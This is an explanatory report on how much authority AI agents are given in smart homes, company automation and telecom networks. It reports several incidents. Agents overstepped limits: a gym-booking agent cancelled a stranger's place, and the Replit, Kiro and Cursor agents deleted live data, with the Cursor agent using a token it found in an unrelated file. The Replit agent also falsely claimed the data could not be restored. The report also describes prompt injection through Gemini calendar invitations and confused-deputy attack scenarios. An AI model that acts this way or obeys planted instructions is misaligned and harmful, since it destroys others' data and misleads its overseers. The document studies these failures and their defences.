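| Action when an appliance finishes | 72% | 92% |
| Two or more appliances timed together | 56% | 44% |

An agent handles an impossible request successfully if it recognises the obstacle and tells the user. GPT-4.1, an older model, often noticed the obstacle but acted anyway. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist, it ran the one in the living room. GPT-5.1 was also slow, taking nearly two minutes on average to handle an implied wish that could be fulfilled.

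GPT-4.1 satisfied 44% of the implied wishes that were possible to fulfil, and letting it ask for clarification and giving it feedback after failures raised this only to 54% at most. Some of the failures came from timing rather than misunderstanding. The model often told lights to change over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked them immediately. When the simulator waited three seconds before checking, the model's score without clarification or feedback rose from 44% to 62%.

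Scheduling matters more for the resident on her way to work, because nearly everything she asked for has to happen later. If a model sends a wrong command for immediate execution, it receives an error and can try again, and more than 40% of the successes on explicit commands involved such a recovery. A scheduled command returns only a confirmation that the schedule exists. When Seo and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules, it repaired at most 18.5% of the failures on commands that depended on an appliance finishing, and none of those that involved timing appliances together. When it received an immediate failure notice, which real homes often don't provide, it recovered in 55 to 67% of cases.

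*SMH-Bench* (2026), by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tests newer models in homes with up to 135 devices. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85% of 1,100 tasks when it could query the home as it worked. It completed 92% of the ambiguous requests, where a model also has to decide whether to act or ask, but only 64% of the tasks that involved setting up an automation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on ambiguous requests rose from 61% to 91% when it could query the home instead of relying on a single summary. This is a much larger gain than GPT-4.1 made in SimuHome, though the models and tasks differ. Every model the researchers compared did worse in larger homes. When given a full summary of the home, Gemini scored 95% in the simplest homes and 84% in the largest.

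Newer models will probably do better on all of these tests, but the tests have limits. Language models phrased the requests in all three benchmarks, and people who are tired or cross may phrase them differently. A simulator also cannot check whether the drop in humidity it records made anyone feel more comfortable.

### Acting without a request

Before an assistant can act unprompted, it has to notice that something is wrong. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 records of normal and abnormal homes. The abnormal ones included a heater and an air conditioner running together, a door left unlocked while the residents were away, and a kitchen tap running for too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged 66% of the records that showed a single moment and 58% of those that covered a period of time. Models that noticed a problem often gave the wrong cause. The researchers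 created the abnormal records by editing normal ones, so the error rate in real homes could be higher or lower.

None of these four benchmarks tests the assistants that Amazon, Google, Apple and Samsung sell. Those products may add safeguards, restrict their models or run cheaper ones, so the scores don't establish what the assistants do unprompted in late 2026. Seo and colleagues count Amazon Alexa and Google Home among the first tool-using agents sold on a large scale, and wrote in 2025 that they still couldn't handle many everyday requests.

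Home Assistant, the open-source project, sets clearer limits on what a language model can do. According to *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, its built-in interface for language models accepts only predefined kinds of request about devices the owner has exposed to the model, and excludes all administrative tasks. The researchers found this too restrictive and connected their agent to a more general interface. The agent then switched real lights on and off and wrote working automations, but the researchers kept critical devices out of the trial.

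### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, who was trying an open-source agent program called OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to NDTV's retelling, *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the agent booked him into a gym class months before booking was permitted. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place, and when Andrew told it to undo this, it could not.

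IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that the booking system did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the reservation. It also says Andrew took first place, but removing one person would only move him from fourth in line to third, the position the agent reported.

The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user meant (ASD, 2026). The early booking fits this well, because the website displayed a limit that its software did not enforce. The removal fits less clearly, because Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent said it had been testing the system when it cancelled a real person's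 place. ASD also lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries as causes of unsafe actions, and both seem to apply.

Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether the agent's user should have requested a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". People leave such limits out because they expect any listener to share them, and nobody could list them all. A home agent told to "keep the bill low" could switch off the freezer, or charge the car from a socket that the whole apartment building pays for. The gym story is one incident, so it does not show how often agents overstep such limits, and the public account rests on what the user and his agent reported.

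### Instructions hidden in an invitation

An agent can also act on an attacker's wishes. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) studied three Google assistants based on Gemini models: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, a form of prompt injection. When the user later asked an ordinary question about their calendar or email, the assistant read the hidden text and carried out its instructions with the user's permissions.

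The paper describes 14 scenarios. In three of them, the mobile assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights in an apartment. Others involved deleting appointments, leaking emails and streaming video of the user. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and for the disinformation scenario they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration.

To rate the risks, they adapted a method from car security that combines the likelihood of an attack with its worst consequence. They rated opening the windows critical because someone could photograph the residents in their own home. The danger of a burglar climbing in would alone have rated "very high", one level lower. They rated the boiler and the lights high. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%, though the paper gives 73%) rated high or worse. Most attacks rated "very likely" because they needed only the victim's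 email address, a laptop and a common request to the assistant. A user who blocks calendar invitations from strangers is harder to reach.

Nassi and colleagues reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. By June the company said it had added user confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects injected instructions. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that the confirmations cover attempts to control devices. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed them working.

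Google says it validated the fixes in internal tests. The researchers did their re-rating without repeating their attacks. They based the lower risk ratings, which run from very low to medium, on an estimate of how much harder an attack would become with defences they proposed. Their method scores likelihood as the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3. With the defences, the average is about 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". If an attacker needed the skills of a computing graduate rather than those of someone with a doctorate in AI, the average would be 1.33, and the risk of an attacker opening the windows would go from medium back to high.

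### People who did not give the instruction

One person's wish may also affect others, such as a grandfather who lives in the home, a guest or the neighbour downstairs. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on this problem, traces part of it to the standard conversation format, which has one "user" role, and to training, which commonly reduces people's preferences to a single score. An agent that hears "I'm cold" from the grandfather and "I'm boiling" from his granddaughter may treat them as one person who changed their mind.

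Even when the agent knows who spoke, it needs a rule for whose comfort counts. If it adds up everybody's degree-hours, three healthy people who like a cool house can outweigh one who is ill. If it obeys the person who set it up, the father depends on his daughter remembering him each morning. A household could instead agree on a minimum temperature for each occupied room and let the agent save money as long as it keeps those rooms at or above their minimums.

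To interpret wishes better, an agent also tends to need more information about everyone present. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* suggests that a future system could use home cameras to tell whether the user is resting or exercising. The same cameras would record visitors and the cleaner, who may not know that an agent is watching. Running the model inside the house reduces the data that outside companies receive, but the small models suited to this are weaker. The smallest one in *SMH-Bench* completed 57% of tasks and 21% of the automations. Even with a local model, the person who runs the system can read its records about everyone else.

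Residents need some privacy from one another as well. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes rules about what a robot may tell each person. The robot must not give a delivery driver a tour of the house or information about the residents, and it must not tell one resident's secret to the person it is being kept from. It may tell a roommate whether someone is home. A heating agent could inadvertently break such a rule by explaining its actions. For example, if the mother asks why the heating came on at eleven, the true answer may be that her daughter skipped school.

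A home agent's choices can affect neighbours, who have no account on the system and no way to object. An agent that runs the washing machine at three in the morning, when electricity is cheap, may wake the people downstairs. If thousands of homes shift their demand to the same hour, they could strain the grid.

### Confirmations and narrow permissions

One reply is that ordinary precautions are enough. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task needs, so a heating agent could access the thermostat but not the windows, locks or email. A resident would also have to approve any risky action beforehand, which is known as keeping a human in the loop. ASD recommends both precautions to individuals, and human approval especially where an agent deals with outside services or other users.

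These precautions would have kept the windows closed. An agent without access to windows cannot open them, whatever an invitation tells it to do, and a question about opening them would puzzle a resident who had only asked about her day. But limiting an agent's access can also deprive it of information it needs to interpret a wish. The heating agent needs to know from the resident's calendar when she will be home, and Nassi and colleagues hid their instructions in that calendar. A small fixed program could avoid the problem by reading the calendar and telling the agent only when she will be home.

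The gym case is harder because Andrew's agent needed access to the booking system, and he had no reason to suspect that this access let it cancel other people's reservations. An approval request would have protected the stranger only if it described the action fully. Andrew would probably have refused if asked "Cancel another member's place?" but agreed if asked "Move you up the list?" The agent writes the request, so if it misunderstands the situation, the request can be misleading too. The person who answers is also often not the one affected. For example, the daughter can approve 17 degrees from her office while her father sits in the cold.

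Neither precaution helps when an agent fails to do something it should. The agent won't request approval if it doesn't notice a running tap, or if a scheduled command fails without an error. Asking about everything wouldn't solve this either, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

Limits on values cover some of the remaining cases. A safety module could keep occupied rooms between 18 and 23 degrees and block commands to cut power to the freezer. The agent could also turn a wish into a short plan and have the resident approve it once. In the winter example, the plan might be "17 degrees until four, then 21 by six". Reading it before she left, the resident might remember that her father was staying at home.

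## Enterprise automation: authority delegated to an agent

A company that puts an agent in charge of its invoices delegates to it the authority to commit money in the company's name. The company has to decide what the agent may do, for whom and for how long. Authority differs from access, which is what the company's software lets someone do. Clerks often have more access than authority, and employers rely on their judgement to stay within their authority. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of NormCyber, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

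### One invoice, two kinds of automation

Suppose a company orders 40 office chairs at $100 each. Many companies pay for such orders through a scripted workflow or through robotic process automation (RPA), in which software follows a fixed script through the screens of other programs, clicking and copying as a clerk would. The script might contain this rule:

> If the supplier is on the approved list, the invoice number is new, the quantities and prices match the purchase order and the delivery record, and the total is under $5,000, then schedule payment to the bank account on file. Otherwise, send the invoice to a clerk.

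If all 40 chairs arrive and the supplier bills $4,000, the script pays. An agent would normally do the same, but it would cost more and might make a mistake, so the script is better for routine invoices.

Now suppose only 38 chairs arrive. The supplier bills $3,800 for them, adds $150 for express delivery and deducts a $90 credit from an earlier order, for a total of $3,860. The supplier also has a new name and asks to be paid into a new bank account. No rule covers this combination, so the script sends the invoice to a clerk.

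An agent can do most of the clerk's research. It finds the delivery record, the credit note, and an email in which the warehouse manager agreed to pay for express delivery. Another email announces a merger, which explains the new name. The arithmetic is right, but paying now would be careless. The warehouse manager may have no authority to accept extra charges, and a fraudster trying to redirect a payment would send this kind of merger announcement.

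A written delegation can settle both points in advance:

> For the accounts department, until 30 June, the agent may read purchase orders, delivery records, credit notes and the invoice mailbox. It may approve invoices of up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a day in total, including up to $50 in extra charges, for payment to the bank account on file. It may not add suppliers or change bank details.

Under these terms, the agent collects the documents and passes the invoice to a clerk, who decides about the $150 and phones the supplier on a number the company already had. Because agents work fast, without the daily limit, 100 wrong approvals just under the single-invoice limit could cost nearly $500,000 before anyone noticed. The payment software also has to enforce the limits, since a model may not follow limits that exist only in its instructions.

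### Least privilege when nobody knows the steps

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to apply least privilege by limiting an agent to only the resources, operations and periods its job requires. They also advise replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, they recommend just-in-time credentials, which the agent receives only when it needs them.

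Deciding in advance what access to grant is easier with a script, because its author can list every file it opens. An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can be sure beforehand which records it will need, and a company may give it access to everything it might use. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit, in which nearly three-quarters of respondents said agents often receive more access than necessary. Just over half said agents at least occasionally inherit access meant for people or other systems. A company can instead start an agent with permission to read a few records and have separate software grant more access for one subtask at a time.

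An agent with more access than the people instructing it can become a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, even though the employee doesn't have permission to delete them directly.

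One defence is to allow an action only if both the requester and the agent have permission to perform it. The request to delete the logs would then fail. This check wouldn't stop an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice, because the software would still treat the accounts department as the requester. In that case, only the limits on the agent's own access would contain the damage.

Permissions also go out of date. If software checks them only when an agent starts, a clerk who moves from accounts to sales in March may still be able to give the invoice agent orders in June. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to a customer support agent. The agent keeps using stored permissions, which lets the attacker into account management and then into neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking each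 request against current rules at one central point. This stops agents from acting on outdated permissions, but every agent then depends on that point working.

Companies sometimes give several agents the same secret key. This is convenient, but a thief who steals the key from the least protected agent gets the access of all of them. The logs also don't show which agent acted, and cancelling the key stops every agent that uses it. The agencies therefore want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and want organisations to refuse any agent missing from a central register.

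### The procurement agent

The agencies published this guidance on 1 May 2026. It was the first that the five countries had issued specifically on the security of agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). The guidance's most detailed scenario combines several of these faults. A hypothetical organisation has an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To save trouble, the organisation grants the agent broad access and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully worded requests.

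The agencies don't list the access the agent needed, so the "Needed" column below is an inference from its two jobs.

| | Granted | Needed | What the intruder gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial systems | Broad access | Reading orders and budgets; approving limited payments to known vendors | Power to approve payments |
| Contracts | Broad access | Reading the contract for the current purchase | Power to modify contracts |
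| Email | Broad access | One procurement mailbox | Probably the means to write to vendors as the agent |
| Permission checks | Once, at deployment | Before every payment or change | Access that nobody reviewed again |

The logs looked normal because every entry was accurate. A line such as "procurement agent approved payment 4471" records an action by an agent that had permission to approve payments, but it leaves out the request that prompted the approval and the tool that delivered the request. Detection software that looks for unusual identities or forbidden actions would find neither. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and preventing agents from writing to the logs.

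Narrower access wouldn't have kept the attacker out of the compromised tool. But if the agent could pay only known vendors at the accounts on file, the attacker would need a dishonest vendor to profit from a payment. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, and the scenario also shows how quickly a clerical job can become riskier than that.

### How small error rates add up

Delegated work can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose an invoice takes 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole invoice right is:

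> *P*(all 20 steps right) = *p*<sup>20</sup>

Suppose an agent processes each invoice in 20 steps, and errors at each step are independent. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, about 82% of invoices would be correct, and about 180 of every 1,000 would contain an error. At 95% per step, only about 36% would be correct. To get 95% of invoices right, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.7% of steps.

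The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If an agent misreads 5% of invoices at the start, gets every step of those wrong, and handles the rest perfectly, its success rate is 95% per step and also 95% per invoice. The calculation also treats all errors alike, though a typing error in a letter does much less harm than a payment to a fraudster.

Checking each step can raise the success rate considerably. Suppose a check detects four out of five mistakes, and the agent then gets one more try with the same 95% chance of success. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. If the check detects only one mistake in five, the rate is 44%. This can happen when the checker is another copy of the same model and misreads the invoice in the same way. Both calculations assume that the check never rejects correct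 work and that the agent can undo its mistakes.

Recovery also depends on feedback. In the home simulations by Seo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 recovered far more often when it received an immediate failure notice than when it reviewed its own schedules. In office work, only some errors trigger such a notice. Payment software can immediately reject a supplier number that doesn't exist, but it confirms a payment to the wrong supplier as usual.

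### Deleted databases and a cloud outage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, he ordered a code freeze and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live database, including records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

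Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. SaaStr calls the false claim a lie. It also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the claim may have been a plausible guess rather than a deliberate deception.

The agent wrongly ran destructive commands during a code freeze. These affected live data because Replit used the same database for testing, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced, and said the company had begun separating test and live databases automatically. The agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation. The company also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode would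 enforce a code freeze.

The facts of a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are less clear. The Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire.

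In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The reply doesn't mention the reported decision to delete the environment. The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon denied that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

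The two accounts of the December outage can both be largely true, since the outage may have required both a bad choice by the agent and a badly configured role. Amazon said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It argues that any tool could have caused the same damage, but doesn't address how often different tools would do so. An engineer with the same role might have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings.

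The best documented case of 2026 involves PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the 24 April incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion erased the live database and its volume backups within nine seconds.

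Customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as both sides confirmed (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

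When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the instructions it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user had not requested. Crane calls this a confession, but a model generates such an explanation after the event and it may not describe what caused the action, so the sequence of commands is better evidence.

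Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says Railway never warned him that it could delete data. He also says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by environment or resource. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make this option obvious. Even these narrower tokens limit where a program can act, not which operations it can perform there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

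Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but did not give programs that delay when they sent the same command through its programming interface. It has since extended the delay to programs and to the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says a human who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. He gives no figures, but his description fits the PocketOS case, in which a failed login led to a deletion, fairly well.

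### Fixing the agent or fixing its access

The three companies mostly responded by limiting access or making mistakes reversible. These measures work even if the next model makes the same error, and they also protect against careless employees. Crane similarly argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems the model calls have to enforce the limits.

The agent's behaviour still matters, because companies rarely know about every stray token on their computers. An agent that stops when its own credentials fail is safer than one that looks for others. A company's internal controls also do little to protect other organisations' systems, such as the Australian national health database that an OpenAI agent reportedly hacked while conducting research. Requiring a person to confirm every deletion would also stall the routine software updates that companies run unsupervised through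 Railway's interface. A delay before permanent deletion avoids most of this disruption, but a company can't use the same method for an email it has already sent.

It is hard to say how common such failures are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agents in use. In a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, also reported by ITPro, half said they had confirmed or suspected an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved in live use. Cyera and Salt both sell security products, and a suspected unexpected action may be trivial. But more than four in ten of those who reported an incident said an agent had modified or deleted data.

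### How many companies delegate work to agents

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at about 22%. Use within any single function was much lower. Across all respondents, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

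The financial results have not kept pace. Some 37% of respondents attribute any operating profit (strictly, earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same share as the year before. Only about 6% attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and call its impact significant. By contrast, 80% say AI has improved their own productivity. About one in five say operating costs have limited their organisation's use of AI.

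These figures are weak evidence of whether agents increase profits. The profit question covers all AI, including chatbots and older prediction models, and the answers are respondents' own estimates. The share of companies reporting any effect could also stay flat while the effect grew at companies that already had one. Large organisations may have started using agents too recently for the effect to appear in their accounts.

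"Scaling" is also a loose measure of how much authority companies delegate to agents. McKinsey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, but an agent that only drafts replies for staff to send can meet that definition. The survey's adoption figures don't show how many of these agents can approve a payment or delete a database.

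## Telecommunications networks: operator intent and levels of autonomy

A mobile network consists of a core, which routes calls and data, and cells, which are the areas its radio transmitters cover. For each cell, engineers can adjust the antenna's tilt and power, the signal strength at which phones move to the next cell, and many other settings. A national network has thousands of settings, far more than its staff could keep tuning by hand. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), an operator may run equipment from several vendors across millions of cells and service configurations, and receive more alarms in a day than a control room can read. Base stations, which contain the transmitters, constantly report their load and signal quality, so software soon gets feedback on a change to the settings.

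Network operators automated early. The standards for 4G networks already included self-organising functions, such as registering a new cell with its neighbours or moving traffic away from a busy one. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) maps those functions onto the control loops of newer networks. In Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, T-Mobile US's chief technology officer says the company used its automation to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments and keep customers connected during a winter storm in January 2026. The article gives no figure for how many customers this helped.

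### From commands to intents

An intent, like a policy in IBM's autonomic computing, states the desired result and lets the system that receives it decide how to achieve it. TM Forum, an association of network operators and their suppliers, wants customers to be able to state goals in ordinary language. In its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), generative AI would translate these goals into formal expressions that network software can act on.

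Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, give the example of an operator that wants emergency video to have priority around a stadium until a sports event ends. An interpreter turns the request into a policy with three main fields: the class of traffic, the cells and the priority. Each field takes a value from a fixed list, which leaves much less room for interpretation than telling a home agent to keep a house "comfortable".

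Network intents also tend to have measurable targets, such as a minimum speed. *Concepts and background*, from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, defines intent handling as translating the intent into operations and reporting whether the network fulfils it. But a busy cell has a fixed amount of radio capacity, so giving emergency video priority slows other users' connections, and the intent may not specify whose.

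### TM Forum's levels

An autonomy level says how much of sensing, deciding and acting is left to the system. TM Forum uses six levels and divides the work into five kinds of task:

| Level | Senses | Analyses | Decides | Acts | Handles intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Both | People | People | Both | People |
| 2, partial | Both | Both | People | System | People |
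| 3, conditional | System | Both | Both | System | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

Suppose a cell is overloaded. At Level 0, an engineer reads the load reports, works out the cause and changes the settings. At Level 1, a script collects some readings and applies a change the engineer specified. At Level 2, software also helps to find the cause, but the engineer still chooses the remedy. At Level 3, the software chooses some remedies itself, under policies that people wrote. At Level 4, it works out its own policy from an intent such as a minimum speed, and at Level 5 it does the whole job in every situation.

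The largest change under the author test (who chose the response?) comes between Levels 3 and 4. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, which divides tasks the same way, states that a Level 3 system closes the loop using control information that people defined. A Level 4 system generates that information from the intent, although people still define how it handles intents. 3GPP adds that a human-reviewed decision overrides the system's decision at every level.

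The role of people at Level 5, the top level, is less clear. According to Telecoms Tech News, a Level 5 system sets its own intents. But 3GPP defines intent handling as translating an intent and checking the result, so a Level 5 network could still get its intents from people.

### The user's role

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, notes that researchers grade autonomy by an agent's performance, by its role or by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base theirs on what the user does:

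| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency off-switch as the only control |

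The level numbers on Feng and colleagues' scale do not correspond to those on TM Forum's. For example, an agent might find a fault, plan the repair and wait for an engineer to approve it. This is Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the engineer acts as an approver, but Level 3 on TM Forum's, because people and the system share the decision. If the engineer could also rewrite the plan and do half the work, the agent would drop to Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale but stay at Level 3 on TM Forum's. 3GPP explicitly leaves the pattern of collaboration out of its framework.

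Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean a better agent. TM Forum, by contrast, describes its levels as stages of a journey to Level 4, which many operators have publicly committed to reaching. But an operator could reasonably stop at Level 3 for tasks where a mistake would be expensive.

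A single autonomy level also hides differences within a network. 3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level* describes a Level 3 fault management system that filters alarms and recognises faults by itself, but predicts faults and decides on repairs only for certain ones. Two Level 3 operators can therefore leave very different faults to their engineers. For network optimisation, Level 3 covers a different set of tasks.

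An operator's average level can hide where people still make the decisions. An operator that scores 4 on saving energy and 2 on fault management has the same average as one that scores 3 on both, but people at the first operator still make every repair decision. TM Forum avoids part of this problem by assessing "scenarios", which each combine one kind of operation with one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. In its table, Levels 1 to 4 apply only to "select scenarios", a detail that press releases rarely mention, according to Telecoms Tech News.

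### Control loops at three speeds

The radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), standard interfaces let an operator run control programs on separate controllers, and the programs differ by how fast they have to respond. *dApps* (2025) lists what happens at each speed:

| Time for one loop | Where the program runs | Typical work |
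|---|---|---|
| Over 1 second | Non-real-time controller, in programs called rApps | Setting policies, managing AI models, dividing the network into virtual "slices" |
| 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Near-real-time controller, in programs called xApps | Moving phones between cells, balancing load |
| Under 10 milliseconds | Base station | Scheduling transmissions, steering radio beams |

Researchers have proposed dApps so that operators can add their own programs to the fastest control loop, but the O-RAN specifications do not yet include them as a control tier, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026).

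LLMs are slow by these standards because they produce their answers piece by piece. Li, Wang and colleagues timed several models as they turned intents into policies on a small network of real control software. The median time to interpret an intent ranged from 0.29 to 2.35 seconds, depending on the model. Sending a policy between the two controllers took less than 20 milliseconds, and passing the command to the base station took about 3 milliseconds. Of two LLMs running on remote servers, GLM-5.3-Flash met the one-second limit on 17.9% of calls and Qwen3.8-Flash never did. Jev-1.13.0, a model that picks each field of the policy from a list instead of writing it out, met the limit on 99.8% of calls.

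The slower models were no less accurate. With readings from 57 cells, GLM-5.3-Flash got 97% of policies right and Jev-1.13.0 got 91%, though the difference may be due to chance. A simulation of 21 cells showed no clear increase in missed service targets when an LLM on a remote server replaced the faster model under the study's standard conditions. Having a model adjust every cell each second also did not clearly reduce missed targets, compared with setting a policy once and leaving the rest to an ordinary numerical program. These results fit the division of labour described earlier, with an LLM in the slow outer loop and simpler programs in the fast ones, though they do not prove that speed is irrelevant. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) also proposes this division, but warns that nobody has published a formal analysis of whether radio control remains stable with an LLM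 in the loop.

Even in the slowest control loop, requests can arrive too quickly for an LLM to keep up. When two intents arrived each second, one request in 20 waited more than 20 seconds for Qwen3.8-Flash. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, reviewed 139 groups of papers on software that makes network decisions from language or intents. Fifty of these groups claimed that their system was fast enough for a control loop or time limit, but only four had measurements that matched the claim. In one of the review's own tests, a system met a 10-second limit for every request when requests arrived one at a time, but for none when about five arrived each second.

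### One congested cell

Suppose an operator gives its agent this intent before a football match:

> Until the match ends, keep emergency video above 5 megabits per second in the stadium cells, and keep dropped calls below 1% in every cell.

Half an hour after kick-off, cell A has 600 phones and is using 95% of its radio capacity, and the video is falling below its target. A faulty transmitter or interference could also slow the video, so the agent first checks the alarms and the signal quality. It finds nothing wrong and concludes that there are too many phones. The neighbouring cell B is using only 40% of its capacity.

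The agent then tests a remedy in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network that runs on recent measurements. If phones switched to cell B at a slightly weaker signal, about 90 of those at the edge of A would move. Assuming each phone uses an equal share of the capacity, A's load would fall by 90/600 of 95%, or about 14 percentage points, to 81%. B's load would rise by more, to 58%, because phones further from a transmitter need more capacity for the same data.

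The operator decides whether the agent may now act. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* recommends explicit approval thresholds in higher-risk domains, so that staff can review a proposal before it changes a live network. NVIDIA sells the chips and software for such agents, but this advice does little to help its sales. Here, the operator allows small changes to switching thresholds without approval but requires an engineer's consent to turn off a cell.

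The agent sends the new threshold as a policy, an xApp moves the phones over the next few seconds, and the base stations keep scheduling every transmission as before. The base stations confirm the command within milliseconds, but Li, Li and colleagues stress that this shows only that they accepted it. The agent has to wait for new measurements to find out whether the video improved.

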